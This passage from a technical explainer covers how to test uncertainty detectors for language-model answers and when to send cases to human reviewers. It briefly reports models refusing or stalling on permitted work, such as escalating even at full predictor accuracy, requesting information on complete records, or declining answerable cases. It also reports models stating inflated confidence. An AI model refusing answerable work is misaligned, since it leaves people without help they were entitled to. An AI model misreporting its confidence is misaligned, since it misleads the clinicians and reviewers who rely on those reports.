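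By these definitions, "the 1920s" is graded as not attempted when the reference is "1926", the same as "I don't know". The grader's prompt has no example with a decade, and its other examples are inconsistent. If the reference is 120,000 citations, "more than 50k" is graded as not attempted. But when a question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" alone is graded as incorrect, although it doesn't contradict the reference. Wei and colleagues also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions as a check, and they counted a year alone as incorrect for a question that asked for the month and year.

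SimpleQA reduces the problem by requiring questions to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a similar rule for its factual questions, which typically state or strongly imply how specific the answer should be. This wording makes clear what the reference answer should contain, but a model can still reply with a decade to a question that asks for a year.

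*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and corrects some of the reference answers, including dates that were more or less precise than the question required. It also replaces a general rule about significant figures with an acceptable range for each number. If the reference is 8,282 volunteers, for example, the grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. The grader still marks an answer such as "more than 50k" as not attempted. The original significant-figures rule remains in use, for example in *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which tests models that search the web for news.

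*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) adds a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Its hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among those not fully correct. Suppose a model gives 40 correct answers and 60 true but coarse ones. If the coarse answers count as partially correct, the index is 40 and the hallucination rate is 0%. If they count as incorrect, the index is −20 and the hallucination rate is 100%.

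The boundary between those two grades is unclear. "25" is partially correct when the reference is "24.8", but "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is software version "1.5.0". The grading model determines whether a decade is "nearly complete".

Other prompts are just as open to interpretation. The one in *Cortex* (2026) counts "too vague" answers as not attempted and "incomplete" ones as incorrect, and "the 1920s" could be either. The one in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts an answer that "matches, implies or covers" the reference, so a grader could accept a decade because it covers the year. GRANOLA-EQ, by contrast, lists the acceptable coarser answers. The evaluation framework in UK AISI's *model graded* can give near-correct answers half credit, but AUROC needs yes-or-no labels, so the evaluator still has to decide whether to label those answers correct or incorrect.

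The instructions to the model also matter. In its *SimpleQA Verified* prompt, Epoch AI tells models that wrong answers carry no penalty and asks for a single best guess. Models probably answer with a decade less often, and with a wrong year more often, than they would if the prompt encouraged caution.

Some researchers drop answers with ambiguous grades. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), two grading models agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers, and most of their disagreements involved the grades "partially" and "other", which the analysis excludes. Excluding these answers makes the remaining labels more reliable, but in a detector test it could remove the cases where nesting matters. In the bridge example, dropping the ambiguous answers makes all four scores look perfect.

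### Grading errors can favour one score

A grader with few errors can still pick the wrong score if its errors fall where the scores disagree. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, derive a formula for this using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. For two scores that give answer i the probabilities aᵢ and bᵢ, grading errors change the difference between their Brier scores by

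shift = −(2/n) × the sum over i of (aᵢ − bᵢ) × eᵢ

where n is the number of answers and eᵢ is the grader's label minus the correct label.

If the user in the bridge example accepts decades but the grader requires years, the grader wrongly rejects the answers for B and C, so e is −1 for both. With the two kinds of support treated as probabilities, the scores differ by 0.7 on B and 0.9 on C, and the shift is −(2/4) × (−0.7 − 0.9) = 0.8. A and D contribute nothing to the shift because the two scores agree on them. Support for the answer shown has the better Brier score by 0.325 under the user's standard, but support for the best year is better by 0.475 under the grader's labels.

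Feng and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in real answers. They compared a model's stated confidence with rules that convert it, or the model's token probabilities, into a better-calibrated probability. They used exact text matches with the references to choose the rules and to score them on 141 new answers. The chosen rules scored better than the stated confidence by 0.239. With human labels for the same answers, they scored worse by 0.103 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). Exact matching had marked 48 of the 115 correct answers as wrong, which favoured rules that gave those answers low confidence. On a fresh set of questions, the chosen rule was worse by only 0.017, and the interval included zero.

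Incomplete references caused some of these errors, as they can for coarse answers. Ellinger and Groh compared their model grader with human judgments based only on the references, and the grader matched those judgments on 89.58% of 96 answers. Agreement rose to 92.71% after the researchers checked doubtful cases on the web, perhaps because the grader had recognised valid coarser answers that the references left out.

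Feng and colleagues' grader classifies each answer as equivalent to a reference, more specific, coarser, partial or different. It checks a coarser answer against Wikipedia facts that another program retrieves without seeing the answer. The coarser answer's main score is 1 if the facts support it, 0 if they contradict it and 0.85 if they do neither. On 384 answers with human labels, the grader's average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight alternatives. An evaluator who requires an exact date would need to change this scoring, because an answer that gives only the correct year could get nearly full marks.

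Grades for coarse answers are also less stable. When Feng and colleagues ran four earlier graders twice, "coarser" and "partial" were among the least repeatable grades. A detector's AUROC on nested cases may therefore change when the evaluator runs the same grader again.

### Questions with several correct answers

The mix of questions can also change which score looks best. Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 scores on questions with several right answers and on matched versions with only one. Performance dropped more for some scores than for others when there were several right answers. Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with similarity of meaning, fell from first place with one right answer to eleventh with several. The model's stated confidence fell from second to last, and semantic entropy rose from sixth to first.

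Each question also has a third version that leaves out information needed to answer it, so the right response is to ask for clarification and high uncertainty is appropriate. When Goloburda and colleagues mixed these with the single-answer questions, the best result fell from 0.644 to 0.453, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A high uncertainty score can therefore reflect missing knowledge, several valid answers or an unclear question, and a single overall result doesn't separate them. No similar test compares nested with exclusive answers, but one could be built the same way, using matched versions of each question.

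### Longer answers form more groups

Longer answers contain more details that can differ, so the two-way entailment test can split them into more groups. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to a SQuAD question and the number of groups. The model's answers averaged 4.1 words across five datasets, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B.

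If all ten answers end up in separate groups, the entropy is always 2.303, whether they contradict each other or only add different details.

The correlation doesn't prove that length causes the extra groups, since a model may write more when it is unsure. An evaluator can test how much of a detector's success comes from length with two checks: using length alone as the score, and measuring AUROC among answers of similar length. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the first of these checks in *The Confidence Manifold*, for a detector that uses a model's internal states. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, so it couldn't explain the detector's results.

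### Small samples hide some answers

Entropy estimates from small samples tend to be too low, which can affect AUROC because the error varies by question. It is larger for questions with many possible answers. For example, a model that chooses evenly among 20 answers has an entropy of 2.996, but ten samples can't give an estimate above 2.303.

McCabe and colleagues compared entropies from ten samples with reference values from 100 samples. For Gemma 2 9B, the mean squared error was 0.46 on HotpotQA, where each question has one right answer, and 1.64 on BioASQ, where questions have up to 15 reference answers. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.68 and 1.28, when the maximum entropy for ten samples is 2.303.

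One correction estimates the probability of unseen answers from the share of samples whose answer appears only once. In set C (nine "the 1920s", one "1926"), that share is 0.1, and the correction raises the entropy from 0.325 to 0.526. It raises the entropy of A, B and D by no more than about 0.02, because no answer in those sets appears only once. But 1926 is in the 1920s, and the unseen answers may be other years in that decade, which matter only to someone who needs the year. An evaluator should convert answers to the required level of detail before applying the correction.

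This correction also fails when every answer appears only once. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) introduces an alternative that still works in that case. In simulations with ten samples, it had the lowest average error whenever the number of possible answers exceeded the sample size. A variant came third at detecting wrong language-model answers, so a more accurate entropy estimate isn't necessarily the best detector.

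### Errors that every sample repeats

Wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample can be common. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some datasets, the answer was wrong for nearly half of the questions on which all samples agreed. Semantic entropy is 0 for all questions with unanimous answers, so its AUROC on them is 0.5.

Such errors limit the AUROC of the whole test. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong, and its samples are unanimous on 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Even if the score ranks the other 30 wrong answers above every right one, its AUROC can't exceed 0.83.

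Semantic entropy can be a poor detector when questions target common misconceptions, as TruthfulQA's do. Cho and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60 on that benchmark across four models, including 0.58 for Qwen2-7B. A simple classifier trained on Qwen2-7B's internal states reached 0.94, so the model contained information about correctness that wasn't evident from its samples.

That comparison doesn't show that internal states are generally better, because the classifier learned from labelled TruthfulQA answers. When Cho and colleagues trained such classifiers only on TruthfulQA and tested them on other datasets, their average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across models. On three ordinary question sets, prompting Qwen2-7B to judge whether an answer was true worked about as well as reading its internal states. Which kind of detector appears better can therefore depend on the share of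 misconception questions in the test.

Ma and colleagues use the model's raw token scores before they are converted to probabilities. On unanimous answers, this raised the AUROC from 0.5 to between 0.589 and 0.667. The raw scores contain some information that agreement doesn't capture, but many commercial models don't provide them.

### A test protocol

A test of a detector for nested or overlapping answers can follow these steps:

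1. **Fix the level and the grading rule.** Ask "In which year?" instead of "When?", and decide in advance whether a decade is right, wrong or a separate grade. Compute the score at the same level. If more than one rule is reasonable, report the AUROC under each, along with the share of answers that change grade.
2. **Label a sample of answer pairs by relation.** Two people can label five random pairs from each of 200 questions as equivalent, nested, overlapping, compatible but unrelated, or exclusive. Labels for level of detail are not enough. The labels that Ellinger and Groh use for comparing answers record which one is finer, so they would give "1926" and "1931" the same level without noting that the two conflict.
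3. **Report results by relation.** Separate the questions whose answers are all equivalent, those with nested answers but no conflict, those with overlapping answers but no conflict, and those with at least one exclusive pair. Set B belongs in the last group if the user needs a year and in the first if the user needs a decade.
4. **Use matched sets that differ only in relation.** Keep the question, the group sizes and the approximate length the same, and change one answer.
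5. **Check the confounders.** Use the same number of samples for every question, report how well length alone performs, and give the error rate among unanimous answers.
6. **Give confidence intervals**, including one for the difference between any two scores.

In the third step, some groups may contain too few errors for a reliable AUROC. If coarse answers count as right, nearly all the answers in the nested group may be right, leaving only two or three wrong ones to compare them with. The share of right answers that the detector flags at a fixed threshold is then more informative. For example, a threshold of 0.65 on semantic entropy flags the right answer for set A. The overall AUROC also isn't an average of the groups' AUROCs, because it includes comparisons between groups.

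For the fourth step, take six answers of "1926" and vary the other four:

| Other four answers | Relation | Semantic entropy | Similarity-sensitive entropy | Logical Graph Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the year 1926" | equivalent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "the 1920s" | nested | 0.673 | 0.277 | 0 |
| "1931" | exclusive | 0.673 | 0.673 | 1.346 |

The similarity-sensitive column uses a similarity of 0.5 for nested answers, and all three columns assume every comparison between answers is correct. With a real NLI model or encoder, the results on these sets also reflect its errors. Overlapping answers need a separate example with two ranges, because a single year is either inside a range or outside it. Each score can be summarized by the fraction of pairs in which the exclusive set scores higher than its nested partner, counting ties as half. Semantic entropy gets 0.5 here, no better than chance,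 while the other two get 1. Invented sets show how a score responds to each relation, but measuring how often each relation occurs requires real samples.

Confidence intervals for AUROC are often wider than the differences that papers report. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 from 100 right and 100 wrong answers has a 95% interval of about ±0.07. With 1,000 of each, the interval is about ±0.02. Splitting the questions by how their candidate answers relate makes each group smaller, so a test set large enough for an overall result may be too small for the nested cases.

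Two scores tested on the same questions share much of their sampling error. An evaluator comparing them should therefore resample the questions with replacement, recompute both AUROCs on each resample, and take a confidence interval from the differences. Multiple answers to the same question should stay together in each resample because their errors are related.

Evaluators can concentrate human labelling on the doubtful cases. Of 998 answers, Feng and colleagues labelled all 167 on which their grader disagreed with any of three other graders, plus a random 233 of the remaining 831. They counted each randomly chosen answer about 3.6 times (831/233) in the results, to represent the unlabelled ones. They had stored all their scores before labelling began, so the labels could not influence the scores. For nested answers, an evaluator could label every case whose grade depends on whether the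 rule accepts a decade or requires a year, plus a random sample of the rest.

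## Deciding when to send a case to a person

Even with a good detector, someone has to decide how far down its ranking a person should look. The score alone isn't enough to decide this, because a review is worthwhile only if the disagreement could change the action. Two contradictory answers may lead to the same treatment, and the choice of treatment may remain open even when ten answers are all compatible.

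### Comparing the cost of errors with the cost of review

Suppose a wrong action costs L, a review costs c, and reviewers are always right. If p is the probability that the model's answer leads to the right action, acting on it costs (1 − p) × L on average. The system should therefore escalate when

(1 − p) × L > c

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this rule has the lowest expected cost if the probabilities are calibrated. If they are consistently too high or too low, the cost rises with the size of the bias.

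Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong with probability r, the expected loss from a review is c + rL. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that the system should then escalate only when 1 − p > r + c/L. With L = 20 and c = 2, the system should escalate above an error probability of 0.1 if reviewers are perfect, but only above 0.25 if they are wrong 15% of the time.

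Applying the rule in ordinary code is safer than letting the model choose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a simple predictor was on each kind of case, then asked them to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the predictor was about 53% accurate, while two other models would have escalated more than half the time even at 100%. If an error costs four times as much as a review, a model should escalate when accuracy is below 75%. Stating that cost ratio in the prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning as well raised it to 78.8%.

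### Compatible answers that need a review

A model reads a patient's notes and gives ten diagnoses: five of "pneumonia", three of "bacterial pneumonia" and two of "viral pneumonia". The treatment depends on the type, and for simplicity the patient has only one. A wrong treatment has a loss of 20 and a review has a loss of 2, so a person should review the case if the probability of a wrong treatment is above 0.1.

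All ten answers agree on pneumonia, so the entropy at that level of detail is 0. "Pneumonia" is compatible with either type, but it doesn't tell the doctor which treatment to give. The chance of error for each treatment lies between one minus its plausibility and one minus its support:

| Treat as | Support | Plausibility | Chance of error | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 4 to 14 |
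| Viral | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 6 to 16 |

When we use the shares of samples as probabilities, even the lowest expected cost is twice the cost of a review, so the case goes to a person.

The decision can also remain open when no answers contradict each other. With eight answers of "pneumonia" and two of "bacterial pneumonia", Logical Graph Uncertainty is 0, but the chance of error from treating the case as bacterial could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. The rule gives no decision until more information is available.

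The decision also depends on the available actions. If starting both treatments would work for either type and the side effects were a loss of only 1, doing so would have a lower loss than a review. The two errors may also have different losses, in which case the threshold depends on the predicted class, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) points out. Suppose the loss is 5 for unnecessary antibiotics and 50 for an untreated bacterial infection. The threshold is then 0.4 for treating the case as bacterial and 0.04 for treating it as viral.

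### Grouping answers by action

On the severity scale from 0 to 4, ratings of 3 and 4 exclude each other, so five of each give an entropy of 0.693. But if the hospital admits patients at both levels to the same ward and gives them the same care, a review costs 2 without changing how the patient is treated.

To avoid such reviews, a system can group answers by action before computing any score:

1. List the available actions, and decide which answers call for each one before looking at the samples.
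2. Replace every sampled answer with its action. If an answer is too coarse to determine one, record all the actions it leaves open.
3. Compute the support and plausibility of each action.
4. Compare the chance of a wrong action with the threshold.

The severity ratings now form one group, with an entropy of 0. Of the ten pneumonia answers, three point to the bacterial treatment, two point to the viral treatment, and five are just "pneumonia", which leaves both open. Counting those five toward the more common treatment would hide the missing information and make the chance of error look like exactly 0.2.

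Guerdan and colleagues did something similar for items with several defensible ratings by comparing blocking decisions instead of labels. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) apply the idea to errors. They object to counting a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol as equal, because a clinician would act differently on each.

Grouping answers by action discards the reasons for a disagreement. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, a study of content moderation, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let models give two kinds of inconclusive answer, one for missing evidence and one for a gap in the policy. Both can justify a review, but the first calls for an experienced reviewer and the second for a change to the policy. If the system records only "escalate", the record won't show that the policy needs fixing.

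The original labels may also be useful later. A hospital that treats severity 3 and 4 alike today may eventually reserve intensive care for 4, or want to count critical patients. It can't recover the severity from a record that contains only "admit", so the system should store the original answers next to the actions. It should also keep the answer separate from the decision whether to send the case to a person. *READY or Not* (2026) makes this distinction for "indeterminate", which can be the correct verdict whether or not the system sends the case on.

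### Coarsen, ask, sample again or escalate

Escalation is only one of four possible responses to uncertainty, and usually the most expensive.

| Response | Best when | In the pneumonia case |
|---|---|---|
| Give a coarser answer | Everything the coarser answer covers leads to the same action | Doesn't help, because the treatment depends on the type |
| Ask a clarifying question | Someone can cheaply supply a fact that could change the action | Helps if a test can identify the type |
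| Sample again | The range of error crosses the threshold and the model may know more than it wrote | Doesn't help, because the chance of error stays at 0.2 or more |
| Escalate | The cheaper responses can't bring the chance of error below the threshold | Right if no suitable test exists |

A coarser answer is a poor choice if its only merit is that it is hard to fault. In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) generated tutoring replies and paper reviews with a rule that picks the output with the best worst case. The rule sometimes made the output worse by favouring generic text. Choosing the output with the highest average usefulness tended to work better.

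Sampling again with a prompt that asks for the type would help with the eight answers of "pneumonia" and two of "bacterial pneumonia", because all eight might become "bacterial pneumonia". In the original case, even if all five answers of "pneumonia" became "bacterial pneumonia", two answers of "viral pneumonia" would remain, leaving a chance of error of 0.2. More samples also reduce sampling error. If ten answers all agree, the model could still give a different answer up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. It takes 29 unanimous answers to bring that limit below 10%.

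Asking a question is worthwhile if the expected reduction in loss is greater than the loss that asking adds. Suppose a test adds 0.5 to the loss and identifies the type correctly 95% of the time. Testing and then treating has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.5, which is less than the loss from review. Wang and Holmes define reducible uncertainty as the expected reduction in loss, which is the expected loss from the best answer now minus the expected loss from the best answer after more information arrives. A system can estimate this reduction by having the model generate possible replies before anyone asks the question.

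*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses a related method to create training data. Several models answer a query, and an entropy of at least 0.45 among their answers suggests that the query needs clarification. The program then simulates replies to several possible questions and keeps the question that lowers the entropy most. Entropy can mislead in both directions, since varied answers may all be reasonable and identical answers may depend on the same missing fact. *CLAIM* therefore has another model judge whether the query is complete, and a further model settle any disagreement.

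Models are not yet reliable at choosing among these responses. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models 200 partial or complete patient records built from 50 synthetic cases. The models did not all choose the same action on 137 of the records. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information on half of the complete records, even though there was no more to give.

Qwen made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after choosing which missing fact to see, compared with 57.1% after seeing a randomly chosen one. Its diagnoses were no more accurate when it chose the fact, with 64.8% correct compared with 66.7% after a random fact. Yang and Wu also compared letting Qwen decide, abstain or ask for a fact with letting it only decide or abstain. With the option to ask, Qwen avoided 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses but also lost 43 of 105 right ones.

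Allowing a model to abstain doesn't ensure that it abstains on the right cases. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric benchmark, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that experts considered too incomplete to diagnose, although the prompt allowed them to decline. Mistral-3.1-24B diagnosed fewer of these cases, but it also declined nearly 60% of the cases that had enough information.

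### How many errors reach a reviewer

Three medical studies report results at a fixed threshold. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Decision2Care on 546 emergency admissions. Decision2Care gives a probability for every option at each step of a diagnosis. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) sampled 15 answers to each of 706 questions about medical images and grouped answers that entailed each other. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) classified clinical notes.

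| Task | Cases withheld or sent to review | Share of all errors among them | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diagnosis | 51% | 94% | 98.5% |
| Radiology, GPT-4o | 53% | 77% | 76.3% |
| Radiology, GPT-4.1 | 29% | 50% | 68.3% |
| Orthopaedic notes | 28% | 60% | 84.4% |

The figure of 68.3% for GPT-4.1 follows from Wienholt and colleagues' results for their two datasets, although their abstract gives 63.8%.

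Decision2Care sent 277 cases to review, including 67 of its 71 errors. With the costs from the pneumonia example and perfect reviewers, this policy would cost 277 × 2 + 4 × 20 = 634, compared with 1,092 for reviewing every case and 1,420 for reviewing none. The system used a single confidence value from one run. That value separated right from wrong diagnoses about as well as agreement among five runs of language-model agents did (AUROC of 0.831, compared with 0.827 to 0.870).

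Nobody tested whether reviewers would have corrected these errors. In an earlier study that Bao and colleagues cite, four physicians working on similar cases were wrong 22.4% of the time. Decision2Care was wrong on 24.2% of the cases it flagged. If reviewers were wrong on 22.4% of those cases, replacing the system's diagnoses with theirs would barely reduce errors and wouldn't justify the time spent on review. Reviewers might do better if they could see the system's tests and reasoning, but the flagged cases are probably harder than average.

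In content moderation, Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. For GPT-4o mini on text posts, simple scores based on token probabilities sent 37% to 38% of decisions to review and cost at least $132, compared with $127 for trusting every answer. A trained predictor that combined several signals sent 16% to review and cost $38. The gains were less consistent on videos. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, every method cost more than trusting every answer.

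### Reviewers have limited time and make mistakes

If reviewers can handle only k cases, the best policy is to send the k with the largest expected saving. When reviewers are perfect, the expected saving for a case is (1 − p) × L − c. The severity case ranks last despite its high entropy, because reviewing it saves nothing. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that each extra review saves no more than the one before it.

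*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) also argues for ranking cases by what a review can change. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, this ranking left about the same number of wrong answers exposed as ranking by risk alone. Ranking by review value did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the paper's assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer can fix.

Labelling more cases before deployment can reduce the workload later. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) passes uncertain judgments from a smaller model to GPT-6. With 96 labelled cases for choosing the threshold, the median escalation rate was 32% and the resulting risk of error was 5.2%. With 384 labels, the rate fell to 13% and the risk to 2.9%, because a larger sample needs a smaller safety margin.

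Waiting also adds to the loss from each review. If a queue increases that loss by 3, the threshold in the pneumonia example rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The chance that treating the case as bacterial is an error lies between 0.2 and 0.7, so it could be above or below the new threshold.

Telling reviewers that the model has declined to answer can change what they do. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with breathing failure from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On the conditions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with the message "the model defers to you" restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians then left significantly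 more patients without a treatment they needed than they did without AI.

Showing reviewers a wrong suggestion can make them less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with advice they thought came from an AI. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The reviewer's error rate r therefore depends on what the screen shows, so an evaluator should measure it in the workflow reviewers will use.

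### When the wording changes

A new model version can change the score just by wording its diagnoses differently. Suppose it writes three of the five "pneumonia" answers as "community-acquired pneumonia". Semantic entropy rises from 1.030 to 1.366, although the new wording doesn't specify whether the infection is bacterial or viral. A threshold of 1.2 would now flag the case. The support and plausibility of each treatment stay the same, which is another reason to group answers by action first.

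The same threshold can have different effects on different models. In Wienholt and colleagues' results, one entropy limit kept 334 questions for GPT-4o and 499 for GPT-4.1. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when to offer help, and found that the threshold for a 2% false-alarm rate varied more than threefold between them.

Prompts also matter, though sometimes less than the model version. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) used language models to review scientific papers. Removing one sentence about calibration from the prompt raised the acceptance rates of four models by 8 to 21 percentage points. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%.

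Even with an unchanged model, a threshold may not achieve its target accuracy. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that return a probability for each option. Thresholds based directly on accuracy on labelled data missed their target in 147 of 190 tests. A method with a statistical safety margin met the target in all 190, but could still fail on newly collected questions. A 95% threshold set for one model in English held in only 8 of 51 other combinations of language and region, and ordinary typing errors also caused thresholds set on clean text to miss their targets. Rechecking the threshold on each new batch of data helped when the model's performance was getting worse.

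*RADE* (2026) suggests detecting changes after an update by running the old and new versions on the same test requests and measuring how often the outcome changes, for example from answering to escalating or abstaining. This ignores harmless rewording, but it also misses a change from one treatment to another if both versions answer. Comparing the specific actions would detect that change.

### Confident errors that skip review

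Decision2Care didn't flag four of its errors. Bao and colleagues traced each one to a single imaging report, which had raised the system's confidence from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. Without that report, the system reached the right diagnosis in three of the four cases. One of those three is debatable, because the scan showed a real complication of surgery, while the reference diagnosis was the disease that had led to the operation.

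One way to choose confident cases for review is to rerun them with one piece of evidence removed at a time and have a person check any whose answer changes. This would also flag many correct diagnoses, because right answers often depend on a single report. Removing the CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 percentage points among the patients who had them.

Samples can also agree on a wrong answer. In one of Wienholt and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o wrongly identified a scan as "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of 0. Their stricter threshold would also accept a nine-to-six split between two contradictory answers. Only 11 of the 125 questions about abnormalities met that threshold for GPT-4o, and the model answered just 36.4% of those correctly.

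Stated confidence can be even less useful. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found a correlation of at most 0.124 between models' stated confidence and their accuracy. Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for 69.2% of its answers, so a confidence threshold can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones among these.

Errors that don't trigger a review can be measured only by checking some of the cases the system accepted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that people who review only disagreements see only the problems that monitoring has already found. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system in which people check about 300 texts a week, including some that the model judge approved without changes. These checks repeatedly found problems that the agreement statistics did not show.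 If 1% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 accepted answers has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. A sample that size is enough to reveal a problem, but most of the errors will still get through.
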